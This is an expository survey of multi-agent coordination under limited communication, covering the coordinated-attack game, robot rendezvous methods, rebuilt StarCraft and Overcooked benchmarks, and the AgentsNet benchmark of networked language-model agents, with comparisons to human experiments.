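Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. There is a 51% chance that they are in situation 1, where both should choose A, and a 49% chance that they are in situation 2, where both would do better with B. Lizzi always chooses A in situation 1. The table shows the relevant payoffs.

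| A player's own choice | Situation 1, other chooses A | Situation 2, other chooses A | Situation 2, other chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −4 | −4 | 2 |

Only Lizzi sees which situation they are in. In situation 2, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of going missing.

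- Joanna's computer has sent nothing, so no message has reached it. The probability of situation 1 is then 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49 × 0.1), or about 91%. A earns Joanna at least 1.8 points on average and B at most −3.5, so she chooses A.
- Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message went missing (probability 0.1) or it arrived and the reply went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). There is thus a 53% chance that Joanna heard nothing and will choose A. B earns Lizzi at most 0.53 × (−4) + 0.47 × 2 = −1.2 on average, while A earns 0, so she chooses A.
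- Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. The confirmation probably went missing, in which case Lizzi has sent only one message and will choose A. Joanna therefore chooses A as well.

The same argument applies to every higher number of messages, so both players choose A even after a hundred. A more reliable channel doesn't help, because if each message goes missing with probability ε, the chance that a player's last message was the one that failed is 1 / (2 − ε), which is always more than half.

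### Why robots can still coordinate

The proof about the generals shows that matching choices can't be guaranteed, but a team can often accept a small chance of mismatch. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna are robots that share one reward. In situation 2, the team earns 2 points if both choose B, earns nothing if both choose A, and loses 4 points if they choose differently. Their designers can program Lizzi to choose B in situation 2, and Joanna to choose B if at least one message has arrived and A otherwise. If the chance that at least one arrives is 0.9, the team earns 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 points on average in situation 2, compared with 0 if both always chose A.

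Lizzi should follow this rule even if she receives no confirmation. In that case, choosing B loses the team 1.2 points on average, but choosing A would lose 1.9, because Joanna may have received the message and chosen B. In Rubinstein's game, a player who switches to A avoids any loss and leaves it to the other player, but switching doesn't help when the players share a reward.

Repeating a message makes a mismatch less likely. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of going missing, three copies will all fail only one time in a thousand. Underground, however, copies sent from behind the same rock will probably all fail, so the robot may do better to move.

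Teams can also avoid plans that require simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that are often attainable and let agents all act within a fixed time of each other, or at least all act eventually. The Subterranean Challenge did not require exact timing between robots. A report could score at any time before the hour ended, and a CERBERUS robot turned back when its time ran out, whatever the others were doing.

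### Arranging to meet again

Robots that plan to meet need to coordinate, because a robot that turns up alone has wasted the trip. In *FlyKites* (2025) and *BodyGuards* (2026), the robots form a ring, and each arranges meetings only with its two neighbours. In FlyKites, robots that meet by chance exchange data but don't arrange to meet again, which limits the number of planned meetings. In BodyGuards, robots explore when they have time to spare before a meeting.

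*Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) presents a method in which most meetings between robots are optional. While two robots are in contact, they agree on a time and a set of places where they could next communicate. As the time approaches, each looks for a route that passes through unexplored areas and reaches one of these places. If no such route is short enough, the robot skips the meeting. A robot that arrives and finds nobody there waits for a limited time and then leaves. After many missed meetings, the next one becomes compulsory.

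In simulations with three robots, this method reduced exploration time by up to 23% compared with existing strategies. Robots that had to attend every meeting usually had more knowledge in common but had explored less in total. Robots with optional meetings were on average 1.9% faster than robots that met only by chance in a tunnel network, and 3.1% faster in a small maze. The advantage grew to 10.3% when the researchers added passages to the tunnels, since robots were then less likely to meet in the same few corridors.

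Each run ended only when each of the three robots had at least 99% of the map. This rule puts relying on chance meetings at a disadvantage, because the robots may have explored everything but not yet shared it. The simulation also gave the robots their exact positions at all times.

The main difficulty in delivering a message in these systems is the detour a robot must make. *OpenSpace Lab Solution to the IROS 2026 Indoor Exploration Competition* (2026) describes a method that lets robots avoid some detours by handing their data to a suitable teammate. A robot without such a teammate goes back only if it has collected more data and the trip is short enough.

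Diller, Cladera and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, had drones estimate whether their news was worth a detour. Some drones in a team can assess cars, for example, and others buildings. Each drone compares the objects it has seen with those it believes a teammate knows about. For each class of object, it turns both lists into probabilities, P and Q, for how many such objects are really there, and calculates the Hellinger distance

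H = (1/√2) × ‖√P − √Q‖,

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose each sighting is 90% certain. One new car then gives a distance of 0.83 if the teammate knows of no cars, but only 0.44 if it knows of ten. The drone weights each class by its importance to the teammate, adds up the results and makes the detour if the total passes a threshold. If the teammate isn't where its last schedule placed it, the drone stops looking for it until it receives a new schedule.

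Diller and colleagues measured how long a sighting took to reach a drone that could assess it. In a simulated business park, two drones took 74.8% less time with this method than when they met on a timer, while three drones took 31% less. On a sparse farm, two drones took 3% longer than with the timer. Individual delays varied widely, with standard deviations often about as large as the averages.

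The researchers also flew one real drone, with simulated object detection, that reported to a base station. The second and third cars it detected each triggered a report, which the drone delivered after 8 and 138 seconds, respectively. Because the base station could not move, the flight did not test what happens when a teammate misses a meeting.

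## StarCraft and Overcooked: benchmarks rebuilt because too little was hidden

The designers of a simulated benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods, choose what each agent can see, unlike the organisers of the Subterranean Challenge. Even if they hide a lot, the agents may not need any of it. Researchers have rebuilt two widely used team benchmarks that hid too little of what agents needed. One consists of StarCraft II battles, some of which agents could win while seeing almost nothing. In the other, based on the cooking game Overcooked, both cooks could see everything.

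### Winning battles almost blind

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark for cooperation under partial observability. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Each agent sees only what is within a certain distance of its unit and cannot send messages. Good teams learn tactics such as concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time.

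By 2022, the best methods won nearly every game in most of SMAC's 14 scenarios. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents needed to see the battle to do this, by training agents whose observations contained only their own identity and the current time step. The agents also had a list of the actions the game would accept, which still showed them when an enemy was in range.

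In four scenarios, the nearly blind agents did as well as agents with normal observations. With eight marines against nine, they did clearly worse than normal agents but still won often. Ellis and colleagues found only four scenarios in which neither of their two training methods produced a good blind policy. In one scenario, agents trained with the first method learned nothing, while those trained with the second did well. A blind agent may therefore fail because of its training, even if the battle can be won nearly blind.

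In a second test, Ellis and colleagues took the estimates of future reward that trained teams had learned and trained another network to reproduce them without any information about the units. Its typical error was below 12% of the average estimate in all but one of the scenarios tested, so the time step alone was enough to predict fairly well how a battle would go.

### Why a fixed start makes observations unnecessary

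SMAC starts every battle in a scenario with the same units in the same places. If the first state s₀ is the same in every battle, each state and joint action determine the next state, and the agents' policies are deterministic, then the agents always choose the same first joint action a₀, which leads to the same s₁, then the same a₁, and so on until the battle ends. Every observation is therefore predictable before the battle begins, and each agent can replace its policy with a fixed list of actions, one per time step, without performing any worse.

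The online shop would have the same weakness if the same fault occurred every time. The metric agent could memorize one repair, and the other agents' reports would carry 0 bits of information. SMAC's StarCraft battles were not perfectly predictable, but they varied so little that fixed sequences of actions often worked.

More varied battles force agents to use what they observe, but they may still not need information from each other. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choice and that the other agent can't see or work out for itself. SMAC had little of this, because the two sides started close together and units could see further than they could shoot. *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Variance Based Control* (2019) gives a sight range of 9 and a shooting range of 6 for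 six StarCraft battles. A unit could therefore usually find a target without help. Earlier StarCraft experiments, in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), had limited sight to the firing range to avoid this.

### Random armies and hidden enemies

SMACv2 draws each battle's units at random from three types and gives both teams the same mix, apart from any extra enemies. The agents' units start either at random places on one side of the map, with the enemy mirroring them, or in the centre with enemies around them. Sight and attack ranges now differ between unit types and mostly follow the original game.

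| | SMAC | SMACv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal agents | Near-perfect win rates in most scenarios | Roughly even win rates against equal numbers, very low ones for 20 against 23 |
| Nearly blind agents | Good policies in all but four scenarios | No good policy in any scenario |
| Extra error in reward estimates when everything is hidden | At most 7% of the average estimate | At least 12% |

Ellis and colleagues added a separate setting, the extended partial observability challenge, to make agents depend on what their teammates see. The first agent to spot an enemy can see that enemy whenever it is in range. Every other agent gets one random draw, which lets it see the enemy normally with probability p. Otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to that agent for the rest of the battle, even at close range. At the recommended setting of p = 0, only one agent can ever see a given enemy.

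With six agents against five enemies, teams came close to solving the task in several cases at p = 1, but struggled to reach modest win rates at p = 0. Setting p to 0.5 helped little. The gap appeared only after the researchers removed the list of acceptable actions. With the list, agents could favour attacking and rely on the game to rule out targets that were out of range, so hiding the enemies made little difference.

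These units still have no message channel, so they can share what they see only implicitly, for example by moving towards an enemy that a teammate cannot see. They may therefore be unable to match the p = 1 score at p = 0, however well they coordinate.

### Two cooks who could see everything

In Overcooked, two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver dishes in a small kitchen. Researchers often used it to test whether agents could work with people or with unfamiliar agents. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other what is happening there. Even so, agents trained separately often did badly together.

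Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that much of the failure with new partners came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions like those in Hanabi. They illustrate the difference with a variant of Alice and Bob's cat-or-dog guessing game, in which Alice presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which animal it is. Agents trained in pairs still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only about the buttons his own Alice usually pressed. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner.

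To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues recorded situations that arose when separately trained agents played together, then let agents start training episodes from those situations. The agents still trained only with themselves. In the Counter Circuit layout, scores with separately trained partners rose from 59 to 140. In Forced Coordination, they rose from 138 to 193, close to the 200 that agents scored with their own partners. In Coordination Ring, they doubled to 198, but agents scored 269 with their own partners, so the explanation did not account for the whole gap. The recorded situations also came from the same group of agents that later played together, which probably prepared them better for each other than for strangers.

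OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see and adds several recipes. The game picks one at random and shows it on an indicator that, in the new test layouts, only one cook can see. The other cook has to prepare the dish, and the team can lose points for a wrong one. There are three types of layout, each with a simpler and a harder version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other cook, but this costs points.
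- In Test-Time Protocol, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. They can use this to work out what each other's signals mean.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put the first ingredient in a pot and leave the other to draw the right conclusion.

The table's first column shows average scores for agents playing with their training partners, and the other columns show average scores for agents or programs from separate runs. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues, who had language models write programs to play the game, as they did for Hanabi.

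| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play | Varied starting points | Other-Play | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 203 |

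Varied starting points helped a lot only in the simple Demo Cook layout, so the new layouts test more than reactions to unfamiliar situations. Self-play agents typically agreed on a private signal, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

In 2025, Gessler and colleagues expected that solving these layouts would take new training methods. By November 2026, general-purpose language models had largely solved them by writing programs. Knowledge from the models' training data may have helped, but it probably doesn't fully explain the results. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods in every one. Programs by different models also worked well together in two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves.

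### Battles that need messages

Other researchers have built StarCraft battles around information that one unit must pass on. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) used four such battles, called SMAC-Comm. In one, a scout called an Overseer appears next to an enemy at a random spot. Ten Banelings, units that attack by exploding, start elsewhere and have to find the enemy. In another, three Banelings must explode at the same moment, because a medical unit will heal the enemy if any of them is late.

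Bae and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the protocol as code before the agents were trained. They measured which facts the agents could reconstruct from the messages, and GPT-4.1 used the results to revise the code twice. In the first version for the Overseer battle, the Overseer sent the enemy's position relative to its own, which was of limited use to Banelings that didn't know where the Overseer was. The first revision added information about the Overseer's position, and the second added a common reference point and labels for the units in view. Across SMAC-Comm, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first protocols to 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two, nearly as high as that of a team whose members could see the full state.

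### Checking what a benchmark tests

A blind-policy baseline shows whether agents need to observe anything. To find out whether they need to communicate, researchers can compare a team without messages with one that has a full view. Bae and colleagues report both for three SMACv2 scenarios with five units on each side, named after the game's three races:

| Team | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
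| No messages | 61.7% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| Every agent sends its whole observation | 18.4% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Protocol written by GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 58.0% | 42.2% |
| Full view | 64.8% | 56.4% | 40.1% |

A full view raised the win rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points, so messages can help only a little in these scenarios. Messages can also hurt a team more than they could help it. Agents that received everyone's observations could in principle have matched the team without messages by ignoring those observations, but they did not learn to do so within the training time.

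As with language models, the full-view score is not a firm upper bound. In the Protoss scenario, the GPT-4.1 protocol added 9.5 points and a full view added 8.0, so the messages seem to have recovered about 120% of the points lost to the limited view. Part of the gain may have come from the protocol team's extra network, which learned to reconstruct the state. An ablation should remove only the messages and retrain the team with this network still in place.

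In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter blind test than Ellis and colleagues did, removing even the time step from what the agents could see. In one of their games, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97, and agents with neither scored 9.23. An agent with neither can only follow the same rule at every step, but this is enough to score well if each agent sticks to one action and the others learn to expect it. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed cycles, all versions of the trained agents scored below 5. Agents trained with such partners from the start learned to observe and remember, because the cycles began at a random point in each episode.

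*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) later audited 37 scenarios, estimating whether one agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate knew. It did in one of five original Overcooked layouts and in nine of eleven from OvercookedV2. In a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles, it did in two-thirds of the old scenarios and in two of the three new ones that the audit included.

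These figures are only rough. An agent can base its choice only on its own history, so a teammate's information should add nothing once that history is fully accounted for. Positive values must therefore come from the approximations used to estimate the measure.

The audit also found that memory gave no significant advantage in any Overcooked layout, old or new. But its agents played with their training partners, so they could rely on fixed signals. An agent that has to learn an unfamiliar partner's signals needs to remember which ones came before a successful delivery.

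### Realistic or merely harder

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares the limited view in SMAC with that of self-driving cars and drones. Random starting conditions strengthen the comparison, since a drone team rarely faces the same situation twice. The hidden recipe in OvercookedV2 is plausible too, because in a real kitchen only one cook may be able to read the order.

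The rule for hiding enemies in the extended StarCraft challenge is artificial, because a real camera can still detect an object that another camera detected first. Many real teams would also have at least a poor radio, while these units can signal only through their actions. A low score in this setting is therefore weak evidence of how a drone team would perform.

Lower scores on a rebuilt benchmark don't show that hidden information caused the difficulty. SMACv2 is much harder than SMAC, but in Bae and colleagues' tests even agents with a full view won only 40% to 65% of their battles. Most of the difficulty seems to come from fighting with a different army each time. The artificial rule is a better test of the effect of hidden information, because changing p alters only what the agents can see.

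## AgentsNet: language models that can message only their neighbours

Unlike the StarCraft and Overcooked benchmarks, which limit what each agent can see, AgentsNet (Grötschla and colleagues, July 2025) limits whom each agent can write to. Its agents are copies of one language model, and each can exchange messages only with its neighbours in the message graph. The agents lack information only about the rest of the network and what the others intend to do, and none holds a secret fact that the others need.

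### Five tasks on a network of four

At the start, each agent receives its own name, its neighbours' names, the total number of agents, the number of rounds and a description of the task. In each round, an agent can send a different message to each neighbour. After the last round, each agent gives a short answer, such as "Yes" or "Group 2".

Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim are all linked to each other, and Leo is linked only to Kim. The table shows one correct solution to each of the five tasks for this network.

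| Task | Each agent's answer | Condition for success | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | A group number | No two neighbours are in the same group | Ida 1, Jon 2, Kim 3, Leo 1 |
| Vertex cover | Whether it is a coordinator | Every link has a coordinator at one end or both, and every coordinator has a neighbour who is not one | Ida and Kim |
| Matching | A neighbour's name or "None" | Partners name each other, and no two neighbours are both left over | Ida with Jon, Kim with Leo |
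| Leader election | Whether it is the leader | Exactly one agent says yes | Ida |
| Consensus | 0 or 1 | All answers are the same | All 0 |

The solution doesn't have to be the best one. Ida, Jon and Leo would also be a valid set of coordinators because dropping any of them would leave a link uncovered, even though a smaller set would work. Pairing Ida with Kim is valid too, since Jon and Leo are not neighbours and can't pair up.

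In the colouring task, the number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. Kim has three neighbours, so there are four groups, and her neighbours can fill at most three of them. An agent that chooses after its neighbours can therefore always find a free group. But the agents all choose at once. If all four propose Group 1, notice the clash and switch to Group 2, they clash again. *LoopBench* (2025), a benchmark about this problem, gives the example of a ring in which all agents start with the same colour and keep switching together. Random choices help because they make repeated clashes less likely. Two neighbours who each pick one of two groups at random clash half the time, but the chance that they clash four times in a row is only 1 in 16.

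Choosing in a fixed order also works. Suppose Ida proposes alphabetical order in round 1 and takes Group 1. Jon announces Group 2 in round 2. In round 3, Kim announces Group 3 and explains the rule to Leo, who can then take Group 1. Teams of four have four rounds for this task, which is enough if nobody else proposes a different rule in round 1.

Grötschla and colleagues generated 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents from three families. Small-world networks mostly link agents in tight clusters, with a few long shortcuts. Scale-free networks have hubs, agents with far more links than the rest. Delaunay networks link agents that are close together on a flat map. For leader election and consensus, the agents have 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the network's diameter. For the other three tasks, they have 4, 5 or 6 rounds, depending on how many agents there are. A run counts as solved only if the whole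 team's answer is correct.

### How many rounds a task needs

AgentsNet follows the LOCAL model, which computer scientists use to study how far information must travel to solve a problem. In each round, every agent can send messages of any length to its neighbours and do any amount of computation. The model measures an algorithm only by the number of rounds it takes. In the randomised version, agents can also draw private random numbers, and the algorithm must succeed with high probability. *Superlogarithmic Gap Result for LCLs on Trees in Quantum-LOCAL* (2026) gives the usual definition of high probability, which is at least 1 − 1/n^c for n agents and any chosen constant c. With 16 agents and c = 2, the algorithm must succeed at least 99.6% of the time.

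A team can elect a leader in D rounds if each agent keeps passing on the alphabetically first name it has heard. After D rounds, every agent has heard the name that comes first in the whole team, and only the agent with that name says yes.

No method can be much faster. For example, a ring of 100 agents has a diameter of 50. If the agents differ only in the random numbers they draw, then after five rounds an agent's answer can depend only on numbers drawn within five links of it. Consequently, if two stretches of 40 agents have ten agents between them on each side, no number can affect answers in both stretches, and the two sets of answers are independent. If the method always produced exactly one leader, each agent would have a 1% chance of being chosen, so each stretch would contain a leader 40% of the time. But then both stretches would contain a leader 16% of the time, which contradicts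 the assumption that there is always exactly one. The same contradiction arises for any number of rounds below half the diameter.

Colouring, matching and vertex cover can take far fewer rounds in a large network, because each agent only has to coordinate with nearby agents. The lower bound that Grötschla and colleagues list for these tasks grows with log* n, the number of times you must take the base-2 logarithm of n to get down to 1. For 16 agents, log* n is 3, and for 65,536 it is only 4.

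A second standard model, CONGEST, also limits the size of messages. *Agentic Distributed Computing* (2025) explains that an agent in a network of n agents can send each neighbour only about log n bits per round. Identifying one of 100 agents takes 7 bits, so this is enough for electing a leader, but it is far too little for sending a map of the network in one message. Listing 300 links by the numbers of the two agents they join takes 4,200 bits. That list fits into one message in the LOCAL model, but in CONGEST an agent with a single link that carries 7 bits per round would wait 600 rounds for it.

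### What a failure can mean

If messages can be any length and every agent passes on everything it has heard, each agent can learn the entire network in D rounds. *Faster MPC Algorithms for Approximate Allocation in Uniformly Sparse Graphs* (2025) therefore describes any graph problem as trivial to solve in D rounds. In the example, Leo knows every link after two rounds. If all four agents then apply the same rule to pick a solution, their answers will match.

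AgentsNet usually allows enough rounds for information to reach every agent. Leader election and consensus have more than twice the rounds they need. A connected network of four agents has a diameter of at most 3, so four rounds are enough there too. Failures are therefore rarely due to too narrow a channel. More likely, the agents did not settle on a common rule in time, did not follow it, or misapplied it. The language model's limits also matter, because LOCAL assumes unlimited memory, while a model has to find the relevant facts in a growing number of messages.

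Agents can solve AgentsNet's consensus task without exchanging messages. In the classic version of the problem, each agent starts with its own value and the group must agree on one of those values, which forces information to cross the network. AgentsNet's agents start without values, so a team whose members all answer 0 succeeds every time, in a network of any size. Copies of the same model may well lean towards the same answer without communicating. Grötschla and colleagues did not report a run without messages, which would have shown how much of the consensus score comes from communication.

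Leader election has a weaker version of the same problem. If each of n agents says yes with probability 1/n and sends no messages, exactly one says yes 42% of the time with four agents and 38% of the time with 16.

### Scores on small and large networks

The table gives the percentage of runs solved by seven of the ten models tested, all available in the first half of 2025.

| Model | Colouring | Vertex cover | Matching | Leader election | Consensus | Mean |
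|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 73 | 75 | 89 | 99 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 40 | 55 | 96 | 100 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 50 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 22 | 27 | 33 | 92 | 92 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 16 | 36 | 69 | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 22 | 12 | 86 | 99 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 8 | 18 | 19 | 69 | 26 |

The tasks that need the most rounds in theory were the easiest for most models. A leader election succeeds as soon as everyone accepts one proposal, whereas colouring requires every pair of neighbours to resolve any conflict between them. Without the consensus task, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean score falls from 80% to 75% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 45% to 31%. Claude 3.5 Haiku elected a leader in only 19% of runs, about half the rate for agents that send no messages and say yes at random.

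Grötschla and colleagues also calculated partial scores. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's colouring runs, 96% of links joined agents in different groups, although only 62% of the runs had no clashes. For GPT-4.1 mini, 58% of links joined agents in different groups. Random choices would have avoided clashes on at least two-thirds of links on average, because every network has at least three groups to choose from. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini therefore probably tended to pick the same groups as each other.

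Scores fell steadily as networks grew. Teams of 20 to 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents attempted all five tasks, always with 2D + 1 rounds, and the teams of 100 solved almost nothing. For colouring, part of the decline occurs because larger networks have more links, and a clash on any one of them fails the run. A Delaunay network has up to 42 links with 16 agents and up to 294 with 100. If each link had a 99% chance of being free of clashes, independently of the others, a team with 42 links would succeed in 66% of runs and a team with 294 in 5%.

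That explanation doesn't cover consensus, where 100 agents could have succeeded by all answering 0. Agents that expect a discussion may be unwilling to choose 0 without one. If their discussion then leads different parts of the network to favour different values, they have to resolve that disagreement.

### Where the conversations went wrong

Grötschla and colleagues read transcripts from four of the models and found that agents often agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. In a colouring run with eight copies of o4-mini, an agent called Henry sent its neighbours the message "PRIORITY: 42" and asked for their numbers, but never said that it planned to let agents choose in order of priority. One neighbour, Kyle, guessed what the number was for. Two others chose their groups by guessing what their neighbours would do, and three agents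 ended up in different groups from the ones they had announced.

Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them. In a vertex cover run, four copies of o4-mini were all linked to each other, and three of them had correctly agreed that the team needed three coordinators. In the last round, too late for anyone to correct him, the fourth, Jeremy, announced that the network was a star with himself at the centre, so he should be the only coordinator. Two of the others accepted this, although it contradicted what they had worked out. The third, Danielle, noticed the contradiction and kept to the original plan, under which she was not a coordinator. As a result, only Jeremy answered that he was a coordinator, which left the links between the other three uncovered.

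Information that was initially true caused problems when it went out of date. In a matching run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kyle and Dorothy turned each other down in round 2 because each expected to pair with someone else. Both of those pairings fell through, but neither wrote to the other again, and both finished without a partner although they were neighbours.

Some agents helped others unprompted. In another run, an agent called Kayla saw that two of her neighbours, who were also linked to each other, planned to join Group 4, and she warned them both that one of them had to move. But she didn't say which, so both could have moved at once.

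These selected examples don't show how often each kind of failure occurred. Unlike in the two generals' problem, no messages were lost, because AgentsNet delivers every message in the next round.

### Giving the agents an algorithm

If agents fail mainly because they don't agree on a strategy, giving them all the same one should help. Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested this on 15 networks of 16 agents, again with 2D + 1 rounds. In their strategy for the three local tasks, as in Henry's plan, agents with higher priority commit first and their neighbours adapt. Some teams received it as complete pseudocode, a step-by-step description halfway between English and a program. Others received only the main procedure or only the smaller steps it uses.

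The table shows the average error of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error in one run is ln(1 + k²), where k is the number of violations, such as links between agents in the same group. A perfect run scores 0, and one with two violations scores 1.6.

| What the agents received | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 1.99 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Smaller steps, in plain English | 0.55 | 0.78 | 2.21 |
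| Smaller steps, in pseudocode | 0.34 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| Main procedure, in pseudocode | 1.05 | 1.85 | 2.34 |
| Complete pseudocode | 0.76 | 2.61 | 3.48 |

When Rachmut and colleagues ran the same strategy as an ordinary program instead of with a language model, it solved all of these tasks. The network and the number of rounds were therefore enough to solve them, so the errors came from the models.

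All forms of guidance helped with colouring, the task in which clashing choices do the most damage. But in matching, teams with the complete algorithm did clearly worse than teams with none. Their members all had the same strategy, so they must have made mistakes in carrying it out. Many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.12 to 0.49. Of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B improved with most kinds of guidance, while Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed.

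AgentsNet also includes harder versions of the tasks, which ask for the best solution in the whole network, such as the smallest possible set of coordinators. On these, it compares the language models with a second algorithm, which goes through the agents one by one and backtracks after each dead end. Some Gemini teams beat this algorithm, but only because it ran out of rounds. A program that first gave every agent a map of the whole network, and then had each agent run the same solver, would have found the best solution in time. The comparison therefore makes the language models look closer to the best achievable result than they were.

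### People on similar networks

Long before AgentsNet, researchers gave people similar problems. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) seated 38 students at computers and gave each one a position in a network. The students had five minutes to choose colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. They could change colour whenever they liked but could not talk or send messages, and most of the time each saw only their own colour and their neighbours'. They solved 31 of 38 networks, half of them in less than 44 seconds.

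Their task was much harder than the AgentsNet version in one way, because they had only the minimum number of colours needed. In one network, a hub had 22 neighbours and people had four colours, whereas AgentsNet would have offered 23 groups. The task was easier in another way, because people saw each change almost at once and could keep adjusting, while a team of 16 language models has six rounds and then has to commit.

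Six of the seven failures occurred in networks grown by preferential attachment, the process that also produces AgentsNet's scale-free networks. This is weak evidence that hubs make colouring difficult, because four of the six failures came from trials in which people could see the entire network. With a local view, people solved six of the eight trials on these networks. They were also fastest, at 41 seconds on average, in a ring with two added hubs. A full view helped in the ring-based networks, but Kearns and colleagues suggest that in the more tangled networks it overloaded people or distracted them from their own neighbours.

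The order of difficulty was different for a simple program that repeatedly picked a random agent with the same colour as a neighbour and recoloured it. The program needed 378 colour changes on the plain ring and 8,797 on the ring with two hubs. People took 144 seconds on the plain ring, more than three times as long as on the ring with hubs. A network that is hard for people may therefore be easy for a program or a language model.

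Kearns and colleagues counted 181 moves in which people created a clash on purpose to get the group out of a dead end. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* supports the idea with simulations in which agents needed some randomness to find a solution but never settled if there was too much.

In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, Vorobeychik, Joveski and Yu (2017) found that messages between neighbours barely helped people reach consensus. Groups of 20 had a minute to agree on red or green. Everyone could see their neighbours' current colours, so even groups without messages could communicate implicitly. These groups solved 60% of games, compared with 61% for groups that could also write to their neighbours and 83% for groups that could write to the entire network. The researchers found that people reacted strongly to messages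 from neighbours, but that those messages contained little information about the state of the whole group.

Groups of people solved 77% of games when they could report only how many of their neighbours had chosen each colour, compared with 67% when they could write freely in messages of up to ten characters. No one seems to have tried limiting messages to these counts on AgentsNet.

### Hubs, full connection and stronger agents

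Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, reran the five tasks with 4 to 100 agents and added other message graphs, including chains, hierarchies and full connection. In a colouring task with 100 agents, hubs mainly saved time and text:

| Network of 100 agents | Rounds | Tokens | Colouring score |
|---|---|---|---|
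| Scale-free (with hubs) | 11 | 5.7 million | 0.97 |
| Small-world | 15 | 10.4 million | 0.98 |
| Delaunay | 19 | 18.1 million | 0.81 |

Hubs shorten the paths between agents, so these teams ran fewer rounds. The scores are far above Gemini 2.0 Flash's near-zero results, apparently because they give partial credit for colouring. Only leader election and consensus were scored as all-or-nothing.

In the consensus task, only fully connected teams succeeded reliably. Orogat and colleagues conclude that sparse networks split into clusters that cannot merge. But their teams had 2D + 1 rounds, which is enough time, and in the original experiments most models reached consensus on sparse networks of up to 16 agents in at least 85% of runs. The new failures must therefore be at least partly due to how the agents used their messages. Orogat and colleagues also ran each setting only once, which is weak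 evidence for a yes-or-no result. A later section covers how hubs and chains affect office and coding tasks.

Language models can fail to agree even when all of them can message each other. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had language models settle on a number when every agent could hear every other and none preferred a particular value. Agreement was unreliable even without faulty agents, and it became rarer as groups grew. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) adds faulty agents that may send anything. In theory, a fully connected team with B faulty agents can still converge if it has at least 3B + 1 members. Teams of prompted language models failed even when the number of faulty agents was well within this limit, but they succeeded when a classical algorithm filtered the values that each agent received.

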